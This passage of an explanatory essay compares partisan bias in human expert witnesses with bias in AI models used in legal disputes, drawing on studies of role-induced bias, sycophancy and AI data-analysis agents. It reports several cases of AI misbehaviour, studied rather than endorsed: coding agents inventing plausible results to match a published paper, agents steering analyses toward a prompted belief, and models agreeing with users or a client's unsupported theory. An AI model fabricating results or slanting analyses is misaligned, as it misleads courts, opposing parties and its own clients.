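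The researchers replayed each case with clients who were cooperative, deferential, withdrawn or argumentative. Models did worst with deferential and withdrawn clients, and noticeably better with argumentative ones. This suggests that trying to please the client doesn't explain all the failures. If models failed mainly because they avoided conflict, they should have done worse with argumentative clients. Deferential and withdrawn clients leave more for the lawyer to find out, so some of the failures probably come from questions the model never asked.

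A model told to represent one side can fill gaps in the facts with assumptions that favour its client. In a dispute over an online post about suspected child abuse, the client gave the model Kimi-K2.6 short, evasive answers. The model then wrote a memo that treated the abuse report as fabricated and the child as identifiable from the photo, although the conversation had established neither.

Adopting a client's account can also hurt the client. In a third case, a factory worker had signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on leaving hospital after an injury, and believed it was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. A Chinese appeal court rejected invalidity as a ground but cancelled the settlement because it was grossly unfair. Olmo-3-32B-Think, a weaker model, followed the worker's invalidity theory and missed the unfairness argument that won.

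### Data analysts with a conclusion in view

Many expert reports rely on statistics, for example to estimate lost profits or assess whether a chemical raised the risk of cancer. The analyst must choose which records to use, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Several choices are often defensible, and they can lead to different answers. AI systems that write and run their own code, called coding agents, now do much of this work. A survey cited in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that 39% of economists regularly use coding agents.

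In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used three datasets, each paired with a hypothesis, and gave each pair to four models under five prompts. One dataset was used to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, one described it as plausible, one asked for analyses that supported it within conventional practice, and one openly encouraged the model to keep searching for a supportive result.

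The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of that shift came from the agents following instructions, since describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor with access to each agent's full working rejected 57% of the runs under the most encouraging prompt, against 23% under the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

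Agents can also go beyond their instructions. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers asked two agents to repeat published analyses, some of which the agents could not complete with the materials provided. Under an ordinary prompt, the agents correctly reported this. When a second prompt asked them to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the original paper, both invented plausible outputs using numbers from the paper itself. The prompt did not require them to fabricate results.

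A sponsor's preference could also reach an agent without any request for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph of beliefs and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, using their best statistical judgement. For example, when the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some agents received an anti-immigration view and others a pro-immigration one. The underlying model, data and question were the same.

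The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions. Their average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. A gap of 0.8 points remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes, so some of the disagreement came purely from the choice of analysis. The researchers found similar splits on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

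Because the agents logged all their work, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round, the opposing groups got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. When two agents got essentially the same negative result, the anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls.

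Reading the final reports would not have exposed much of this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training found none in 78%. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took roughly 15 minutes, so running many and picking a favorable one would be cheap here too.

Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief mattered little, whereas Miao and colleagues found that it was enough to reverse the average conclusion. The length of the search may explain the difference. Miao's agents hardly differed at the start, but they had to try a hundred analyses and saw the results as they went. Miao's team also gave the agents a position to hold, while Bertran's described how plausible the hypothesis was. If search length is the reason, longer and more thorough AI analyses could be more exposed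 to a party's influence than quick ones.

The belief paragraphs resemble a lawyer's theory of the case, which an agent in litigation might receive as background to an expert's analysis. They don't tell the agent who its client is. None of these experiments tested the effect of saying only "you are working for the insurer," without the insurer's theory or a request for help. Murrie's experts also heard slightly slanted remarks from a lawyer, so a belief paragraph matches part of what they experienced.

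An agent would not be neutral even without a client or a theory to support. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four recent agents no persona and changed only the labels on the data. In one task, agents examined 20,000 artificial health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. They were most likely to say yes when the exposure was alcohol, less likely when it was an unnamed "exposure X", and least likely when it was COVID-19 vaccination, although the numbers were identical. The agents' answers followed the beliefs Yang had measured beforehand.

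Some of this may be reasonable, since background knowledge can improve a conclusion. But a court that asks what a set of records shows may not want an answer that depends on unstated beliefs about the product. A side-swap test would also miss the problem. If a model is equally unlikely to blame a vaccine whether it works for the patient or the manufacturer, Δ is zero even though the manufacturer benefits.

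## Causes of the lean in experts and in models

Experts and models can produce equally slanted reports for different reasons. For example, an expert may slant a report in the hope of getting more work from the same lawyer, but a model has no income to protect. Psychologists' findings about experts are therefore a reliable guide to models only where the causes are the same.

### Choosing the expert, choosing the run

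Some selection happens before any lawyer contacts an expert, because experts decide whom they will work for. Neal measured this in a survey posted to 962 American forensic psychologists in late 2010. Her analysis covers the 206 who worked where the death penalty was in force and said whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. She also scored their support for the death penalty from 1 to 9.

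Most of them (140) would work for anyone, 42 would refuse all capital cases, and six would work only for the court. The other 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. Those 18 strongly opposed the death penalty, with an average score of 2.04, compared with 3.33 for the 140 who would work for anyone. Neal had expected to find a matching group of supporters who would refuse the defence. The sample may have had too few supporters to form one, since its overall average was only 3.08.

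This sorting has a small effect on its own. If each side hired at random from the psychologists willing to work for it, the prosecution's experts would average 3.33 and the defence's about 3.18, a gap of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. But lawyers choose their experts, and a defence lawyer who wants a committed opponent of executions can find one. Neal asked psychologists whether they would be willing to take cases, not which cases they had taken or turned down, and she did not test whether their attitudes changed their evaluations. Capital punishment also provokes stronger feelings than most disputes. She expects similar sorting in compensation claims, where experts may have views on whether people sue too readily, but her survey did not cover those claims.

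A general-purpose model doesn't normally turn down insurers and accept claimants, so experts' self-selection has no close counterpart in models. But a party can still select a favourable result by trying several systems, rewording the prompt and repeating the run. Systems may also differ in their prior beliefs. Given identical figures, some agents were more willing to blame alcohol for cancer than to blame a vaccine, and a manufacturer could look for the model least inclined to blame its product.

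Repeating the run is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model estimates damages, and its answers vary at random around an average of £1.0 million with a standard deviation of £100,000. If the runs are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of n runs will on average be

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and the multiplier c rises slowly with the number of runs. It is 0.85 for three runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 20 runs therefore averages about £1.19 million. A defendant who kept the lowest of 20 would average about £0.81 million. The parties would end up some £370,000 apart even though the model had no lean at all and neither side had altered a word of its output.

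A claimant could do the same with human experts whose opinions varied as much. Consulting three and calling the most generous as a witness would add about £85,000, but the claimant would have to pay all three. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per analysis, so 20 runs at that rate would cost about $34.

Going from 20 runs to 100 adds only £64,000, so a determined party would do better to widen the spread of results. If the runs varied by only £20,000, the best of 20 would gain only £37,000. Runs of a single model share whatever mistakes its training produced, so repeating them changes only the random part of the answer. Changing the system or the prompt can also shift the part they share.

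### Taking a side

Randomly assigning people to a side is enough to shift their estimates. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, on which a real judge had awarded $30,560. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for coming close.

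Among pairs who received no further help, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. These pairs then had half an hour to settle, and 35% failed, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. The researchers asked the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their guesses differed by an average of $4,676, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only 4% failed to settle. The students evidently had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight until the researchers asked them to write it down. Babcock and Loewenstein (*Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, 1997) also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, and report signs of it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards.

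These students were playing the parties, and their own marks depended on the settlement, so their position differed from that of a retained expert or a lawyer. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who argued an insider-trading case in class as counsel for one side or the other, or heard it as a judge. They then predicted anonymously how the US Supreme Court would decide. Over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. The student judges fell in between.

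Most of these students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. The gap was smaller in the one class that had five days to prepare, although that class also read different materials. In two later classes, Spamann reminded half the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but the reminder made no detectable difference.

Such students may simply want their side to win. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tried to remove that motive. They asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine themselves as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case and to spend 20 minutes sketching their side's argument. After the role ended, the students predicted how a real German court had ruled on the same evidence, and earned €5 if they were right. Among the "prosecutors", 64% predicted a conviction, against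 50% of the "defence lawyers". In a second experiment with 92 students, a correct prediction had a one-in-ten chance of earning €100. The students took nearly twice as long to answer, but the gap between the two sides was still 16 points.

Neither result is strong on its own. The first is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the second is not significant even on that test (p = 0.07). Pooling them gives a gap of about 15 points and a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.02, which is more persuasive. In both experiments, the gap was clear among students who answered quickly and not significant among those who took longer. The slower students may have corrected themselves, or may have been less biased to begin with.

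Engel and Glöckner also measured how the role changed the students' view of the evidence. Before learning about the theft, the students rated similar clues in unrelated everyday stories, such as how far to trust a witness who is 95% sure. They rated the clues again at the end. On a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution group lowered its ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points, and the defence group lowered its ratings of the evidence of guilt by 55. Ratings of evidence that helped their own side hardly changed.

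The researchers explain this with a theory of coherence, in which people forming a story about what happened adjust the parts to fit the whole, mainly by playing down whatever conflicts with it. They can do this without wanting a particular outcome, and once the story has settled, it outlasts the reason for telling it. However, the experiment doesn't quite establish the order of events, because the students gave their second ratings after predicting the verdict, and some may have adjusted the ratings to match their prediction.

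A role instruction gives a model a side just as abruptly. The evidence that this changes its assessments, and not just its advocacy, is weaker than the evidence for people. Cho and colleagues found only slight differences in what summaries included, while the debating models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment became more confident in their private bets as they argued. Coherence could explain the second result, since the model placed each bet after its own speeches and would read them as part of the evidence. But models also learn from text in which advocates sound sure of themselves, and they might be imitating that confidence, which would lead to much the same bets.

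Engel and Glöckner's students could not forget the argument they had just drafted, whereas a model retains its side only as text in the current conversation or in a stored memory. If a solicitor asks for a valuation in the same conversation in which the model wrote the claimant's brief, the model is in the students' position. A new copy with neither that conversation nor a stored memory of it starts without a side.

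### Fees, and what training rewards instead

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors and lenders, but the company pays the auditor. After a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them (*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, 2006).

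Experiments suggest that the influence extends to people's sincere opinions. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party biased both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Because the private judgements matched the public ones, the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

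The effect of money is harder to isolate, but a lean can arise without payment for favouring one side. Murrie's team paid the experts on both sides the same amount, although the hint of future work may have influenced them. Engel and Glöckner paid only for accuracy, and Spamann's students earned nothing for their predictions. These studies don't show that fees are harmless, because someone who has earned most of their living from insurers for 20 years has far more at stake than a student with €5.

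Models are not paid fees, but developers reward them during training by adjusting them to make some answers more likely. Training usually has at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they show it better and worse answers to the same request and adjust it to favour the better ones, often relying on human ratings.

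Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on the last stage of training. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings would learn to agree, much as an expert learns which opinions bring repeat business. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage, and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy. The table averages the results across the three models.

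| Sycophantic behaviour | Pre-training | Example answers | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Comforts, hedges or accepts the user's framing when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a further stage of OLMo 3's training that rewards answers a program can check. The models gave up correct answers most often before they were trained as assistants.

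Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. The example answers and the preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers.

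Human approval could still be partly responsible. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, so preference training does push models towards agreement, even if it adds little. Larger commercial models also wrote a good part of the example answers. Those models had themselves been through preference training and could have passed on a habit that began with people's ratings. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out, and results from models as small as theirs may not apply to the largest ones.

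Whatever the origin of a model's lean, it favours whoever is typing, whereas a fee ties an expert to a particular client. The training that produces the lean ends before the dispute reaches the model, so the insurer can't gain its favour by paying more than the claimant. Developers do have a commercial motive, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, they tend to gain when sycophantic models keep users engaged. A company selling legal software only to insurers would have a reason to fine-tune its model on insurers' documents. That would recreate something close to a financial interest, although the model itself would have no stake in the outcome.

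### A lawyer's briefing and a model's memory

A retained expert usually hears about the case from the client's lawyer, who chooses the documents and explains what the dispute is about. This one-sided information probably adds to the lean, though a lean can arise without it, as it did when opposing students in the bargaining and courtroom experiments read the same evidence. Engel and Glöckner let their students reopen any of 12 pages of evidence while drafting. Students in the two roles reopened incriminating and exonerating pages about equally often, so differences in what they read do not explain the effect of the role. But students who reopened the incriminating pages more often were more likely to predict a conviction. If rereading caused this, a lawyer who controls the file can influence an expert just by choosing the documents. Those students may instead have already thought the defendant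 guilty.

A model depends on the file even more than an expert does. Dr Adler can examine the injured worker or telephone the hospital for a missing scan, but a model without search tools can't. The models in *DLawBench* often failed even to ask for facts the client had left out.

Stored history is a less obvious source of one-sided information. Many chatbots keep a record of earlier conversations, or a short profile based on them, and add it to new requests. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They gave five models ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be at fault, with and without a student's history attached. They counted how often a reply did not suggest that the user had done anything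 wrong.

Adding a profile raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from a baseline of 30%), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. Attaching the full conversations instead had much smaller effects on these three models, between 2 and 12 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the share by 25 points, while the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

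The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Length also had some effect, since unrelated conversations with no personal details raised the rate by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a more mixed pattern. They gave nine models requests with and without an invented description of the user, which included details such as age, education and personality, and had another model compare the two replies. The personalised replies were generally warmer and more hedged. But when users asked for advice on a problem, the personalised reply was the more accepting of their view of it in only 27% of comparisons, and the models were more likely to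 challenge the question when they had the description. Personalisation made no difference to the models' judgements of who was to blame in a quarrel.

In debates, where the models gave their own argument and the user then agreed or disagreed, personalisation had the opposite effect. The personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. In a closer test of Qwen3 235B, demographic details alone produced the effect, but neutral text did not. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models infer a role from the conversation, such as adviser or fellow debater, and that personal information strengthens the behaviour that goes with that role.

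The two studies found different results on blame. Jain and colleagues gave the models real people's profiles and told them to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave random descriptions without instructions. The studies also tested different models. An explicit request to tailor the answer may cause a model that knows about the user to be more lenient. If so, a product's design would matter as much as its memory of the user.

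Neither study involved a legal dispute, and in both the history belonged to the user rather than a client. The nearest legal equivalent would be a defence firm whose AI workspace holds years of briefs arguing that claimants exaggerate. Dr Brandt, the insurer's doctor, may have absorbed a similar outlook from years of insurance work. The firm can delete the workspace or start a new one, but nobody can erase Dr Brandt's experience. Until then, the workspace could influence every valuation the firm requests, even when nobody meant to supply a theory of the case.

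### What experts and models can report about themselves

People are poor judges of their own bias. Neal's survey paper summarises research in which she and Stanley Brodsky found a "bias blind spot" among forensic psychologists, who considered themselves less vulnerable to bias than their colleagues. In a separate project, the pair found that psychologists more fully socialised into the profession believed more strongly in their own objectivity. Training may have made them more objective, but it may also have taught them that good psychologists are objective.

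Telling people about self-serving bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, researchers explained the bias to participants before they negotiated. The participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves, and their estimates were no less biased.

A model will readily explain how it reached an answer, but the explanation comes from the same model, reading the same instructions and documents, and may rationalise the lean instead of revealing it. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the AI analysts studying immigration logged respectable statistical reasons for choices that followed the beliefs in their prompts. Models don't always defer to better evidence about themselves either. When Christian and Mazor let models consult a copy that did not know which side the user was on, the models sometimes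 overrode the copy's answer.

Researchers can study a model's internal activity, a source of evidence they lack for experts. Yang and colleagues artificially strengthened their agreement pattern while the models answered 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 100, SmolLM3's sycophancy rose from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, though OLMo 3's barely moved. So in two of the models, the pattern helps produce the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Researchers could in principle look for the pattern while a model values a claim, without asking the model anything. But Yang and colleagues built it from cases where users stated their opinions, and it may not respond to a lean towards a client who isn't in the conversation.

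Murrie describes the lean in experts as unconscious. Applied to Dr Adler, the word means that she did not set out to mislead anyone, believes the figure she signed, doesn't know that working for the claimant affected it, and would probably be dismayed to find out. The word may not fit a model's lean, because whether a model has beliefs or could be dismayed is an open question, but researchers can study the lean without answering it.

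Researchers can test versions of some of the other claims on a model. They can check whether its explanation mentions the client, whether it correctly predicts the answer it would have given for the other side, and whether it gives the same figure when told that only its own lawyer will see the answer. These tests could give different results. For example, a model might predict its own lean accurately when asked but leave it out of every report, and it would be misleading to call that lean "unconscious".

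The last of these checks is weaker for models than for people. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman could treat private judgements as sincere because their participants had a reason to be accurate in private. A model gains nothing from private candour, and it receives a "private" question as just another prompt. If its public and private figures match, that is evidence against a deliberate pretence meant to mislead the court, but it doesn't establish sincerity. *Unreported* is a more accurate term for such a lean because it describes what a court would observe and makes no claim about the model's inner life.

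### Which causes carry over

Selection by the party contributes to the lean in both experts and models. The effect is stronger in models, because a new opinion costs a few dollars and there is no rejected expert who might reveal the discarded ones. This is fairly certain, since it follows from the arithmetic of repeated runs. One-sided information also affects both, and probably affects models more, since a model may have no other source of facts about the case. The evidence for this comes from tests of advice and from simulated clients, rather than from a comparison of experts and models given the same file.

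Taking a side affects both experts and models, but the evidence for humans is considerably better. In several experiments, people's estimates shifted after they took a randomly assigned role, even when they had reason to be accurate. The closest equivalent for models is a set of debates in which they rated their own chances of winning. The effect may be easier to remove from a model, because the model's role lasts only as long as the text that conveys it.

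Fees, reputation and the hope of being hired again can sway experts, but these motives do not carry over to models. Training instead gives a model a tendency to go along with the user, which helps the client only when the user and the client are on the same side. The lack of a financial motive is still weak grounds for trusting a party's model, since Spamann's law students leaned towards their side within 40 minutes without being paid to.

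## Whether a party's AI should be loyal or independent

The law has separate rules for advocates, advisers and expert witnesses, but lawyers may use one model for all three jobs. Whether it is a fault for the model to favor the client depends on whether it is held to the advocate's rules, the expert's, or whichever fit the task.

### The model as an advocate's tool

The argument for a partisan model starts from the client's right to an advocate. A judge in an adversarial system expects to hear two one-sided cases. A claimant whose software presents both sides is therefore at a disadvantage against an insurer whose lawyers argue only for the insurer. On this view, the model needs no duties of its own, because a lawyer signs and is responsible for whatever the model drafts.

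Lawyers' duties to the court and to opponents set the limits on loyalty. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules that states adapt into binding codes. Pullman & Comley's *Candor in the Legal Profession* highlights Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, and Rule 3.4, on fairness to opponents. Under the state version in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), lawyers must not knowingly make false statements to a court or offer evidence they know to be false. They must correct their own earlier false statements on material points, and disclose any binding legal authority that directly contradicts their client's position and that the other side has missed. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 3.4 Fairness to Opposing Party and Counsel* forbids lawyers to hide evidence unlawfully, falsify it or help a witness testify falsely.

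The rules for lawyers allow considerable partisanship. In a contested case, a lawyer's duty to volunteer unfavorable information covers law but generally not facts. Under commentary published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, lawyers may also offer evidence they reasonably believe is false, provided they don't know it is. A model that refused to argue from doubtful evidence would be making a decision that belongs to the judge or jury.

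The word "knowingly" leaves the same gap as the honest-belief test in an expert's statement of truth. A lawyer who sincerely repeats a figure from a model biased toward the client breaks neither rule. Using the model may even have made matters worse, since a lawyer who had worked through the records personally might have known that the figure was hard to justify.

### The model held to an expert's standard

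The argument for independence is that readers may not recognise a model's partiality. People know that a closing speech is partisan and discount it, but a generated summary can be even in tone and give no sign of which party it was written for. Cho and colleagues accept that partiality is a professional norm for advocates, but warn that an automated summary can omit unfavourable facts "while still appearing objective or balanced".

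Some of those readers have no way to check. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, reports that low-income Americans receive insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many people without a lawyer, a model is the only help available. Williams found no research on whether these people can judge the quality of what a model writes.

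Official guidance relies heavily on human review. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. A model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 goes further by requiring anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

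Williams argues that such a review can catch only part of the problem. A reader can look up a suspicious citation, but can find a fact the model left out only by redoing the work, because nothing in the text points to it. The guidance deals with mistakes rather than partisanship, but the point applies even more to a slanted summary, because every sentence in it can be accurate. If reviewers can't catch the slant afterwards, the model has to avoid it when writing the summary.

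The burden of this standard would fall partly on the people it is meant to protect. A claimant without a lawyer who asked an AI for help with a court filing would get a balanced memo, while the insurer's lawyers kept writing one-sided briefs by hand. Experts must also tell the other side when they change their minds, and a model under that duty could not keep a client's confidences. A workable version would have to cover the content of an opinion but not the duties of disclosure.

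### A duty that changes with the task

Lawyers already switch between arguing for a client and advising that client candidly. ABA Model Rule 2.1 requires them to use "independent professional judgment" and give "candid advice" when representing a client. The rule has stayed largely unchanged since 1983, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025). The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* explains that clients are entitled to their lawyer's honest assessment, including facts they would rather not confront. Lawyers may try to keep up a client's morale, but only as far as honesty permits.

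"Independent" has a narrower meaning here than it does for an expert witness. The adviser remains on the client's side and keeps the advice confidential, but must form its judgement without trying to please the client.

A model under the same arrangement would be partisan when it wrote arguments and independent when it estimated something, whether for its own client or for a court. This is closer to how the law treats people than either uniform rule is. But someone has to classify the task correctly, and the party using the model has an interest in how it is classified. An expert can also use an advocate's summary as background reading.

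Switching from advocacy to impartial advice may also be difficult. A model asked for a valuation just after writing the claimant's brief may still favour the claimant, as Spamann's law students still favoured their old side.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Companies that make AI models have their own norms for models that serve one party and deal with another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave, though it acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. The October 2025 version gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build products on the model) and then from users.

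That ranking does not include courts. An expert's duty to the court overrides the client's wishes, but the nearest equivalent these models have is a general instruction to operate within applicable law. A lawyer could write a duty to the court into the prompt, but could also delete it.

By default, OpenAI's models should not mislead users, developers or third parties, whether through false statements or deliberate omissions that would materially change the user's understanding. An explicit instruction from a developer or user can override this default, but context alone can't. Customers who use the models to mislead others may still be breaking OpenAI's usage policies. The models may write one-sided arguments on request, so they can draft a brief without breaching the honesty norm.

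The models must not enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. A lawyer who has made a material false statement to a court must correct it. A model that found the error should raise it with its user, but it would exceed its instructions by contacting the court. Under the advocate's-tool view, a human lawyer must therefore carry out part of the duty of candour.

OpenAI's rules for assessment are much closer to the expert's standard. They say a model's factual answers should not change with the user's stated opinion. A separate fairness rule, which neither developers nor users can override, requires models to ignore irrelevant details. In OpenAI's example, which is a simple side-swap test, a student's proof must get the same score whether the name on it is Mike or Maria. OpenAI wrote the rule with discrimination in mind, but the client's identity is equally irrelevant to how much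 capacity a worker has lost.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The announced changes don't address dealings with third parties, but the August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The memos in *DLawBench* mishandled such premises when they built on a client's mistaken theory.

### A settlement forecast for the client

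Suppose the warehouse worker asks her lawyer's model whether to accept an offer. Her claim would bring in V if she won, a trial would cost her c, and her true chance of winning is p. A trial is then worth pV − c to her on average. If the model overstates her chance by b, she will hold out for (p + b)V − c. When the insurer's final offer S falls between those two figures, she turns it down and loses on average

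$$L = S - (pV - c)$$

which can be as much as bV.

In the earlier example, where she had an even chance of winning £100,000, a trial was worth £35,000 to her after costs. A model that leaned in her favour and put her chance at 70% would lead her to hold out for £55,000. Refusing a final offer of £50,000 would then cost her £15,000 on average.

A forecast slightly biased in the claimant's favour could occasionally help her. The insurer in that example would pay up to £65,000 to avoid trial, so a claimant who sincerely holds out for £55,000 might get it. But once the forecast overstates her chances by more than 30 percentage points, her minimum exceeds the most the insurer would pay. The debating models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment were overconfident by about 33 points at the end. She also doesn't need a biased forecast to bargain hard, because she can know that a trial is worth £35,000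 and still ask for £60,000.

Nobody appears to have measured how much money parties lose when their own AI is biased in their favour, but the arithmetic is enough to show that a defender of partisan models can't want a partisan forecast here. Loyalty has to mean serving the client's interests, which in this case requires the candour that Rule 2.1 demands of lawyers. An AI held to the expert's standard would give the same forecast, but the standard would have to let the lawyer withhold it from the insurer.

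### A negotiating agent

Suppose the worker's model exchanges offers directly with the insurer. She would accept £40,000, and the model opens by asking for £70,000. Nobody expects the other side's negotiator to value a claim impartially, so the expert's standard seems unsuitable here. A model that followed it fully would have to point out the weaknesses in her claim to the insurer.

It is harder to decide what counts as honest. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* covers truthfulness in statements to others. Its official comment ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement a party would accept, because negotiators by convention don't take them at face value. A lawyer can therefore say that the client won't go below £60,000, even if the client would accept less, but can't invent a scan.

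OpenAI has no such exemption by default. Its models should keep a client's private information confidential, so the agent would decline to reveal her minimum but wouldn't misstate it unless she explicitly told it to bluff. OpenAI also permits a lie as a last resort in the unusual case where an opponent frames a question so that even a refusal would reveal information explicitly marked confidential.

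A negotiating agent also has to assess which offers to accept. If arguing makes it more confident, as it did with the debating models, it may reject offers that its client would have wanted. A duty that depends on the task therefore has to set different standards for the two parts of this job. The agent can be partisan in what it tells the insurer, but it has to judge offers using an independent estimate.

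### A damages calculation for an expert's report

Suppose an accountant is retained by a business that lost £100,000 in profit in the first year after a breach of contract, and expects losses for four more years. The accountant asks a model to calculate the total. The model must choose how fast the profits would have grown (g) and the rate at which to discount future money (r):

$$PV = \sum_{t=1}^{5} \frac{100{,}000\,(1+g)^{t-1}}{(1+r)^t}$$

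With growth of 6% and a discount rate of 4%, the loss is about £500,000. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 8%, it is about £414,000. If all four rates are defensible for this business, a model can raise the claim by more than a fifth without stating anything false.

The views differ most sharply over this case. A defender of partisan tools can reply that the accountant owes the duty of independence and must check the model's work. But the accountant sees only the rates the model chose, not the ones it considered and dropped. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, human reviewers found no major error in most of the slanted analyses. If the accountant's only protection is to use a model that doesn't favor either side, then the model must meet the expert's standard of independence for this job, and the claim that a party's model needs no duties of its own is wrong.

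The business could also be hurt, because a judge who noticed that every choice favoured the claimant might discount or exclude the report. The claimant's own lawyers therefore have a reason to want an independent calculation.

### An airline's chatbot and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

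In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada owed customers reasonable care to keep its information accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another.

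Moffatt v. Air Canada is about negligence rather than allegiance, since the airline's chatbot made a mistake that favoured the customer. The tribunal's award contains two C$10 addition errors, both against Moffatt, although the tribunal had no stake in the result. A single answer that helps one side is poor evidence of bias.

The decision would offer less protection against a chatbot that did favour its employer. If the chatbot told a customer with a good claim that the airline owed nothing, the same reasoning would make the airline liable, provided the customer relied on the answer, lost money and found out. But many customers would probably give up. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to fix errors like the one Moffatt encountered than errors that save them money.

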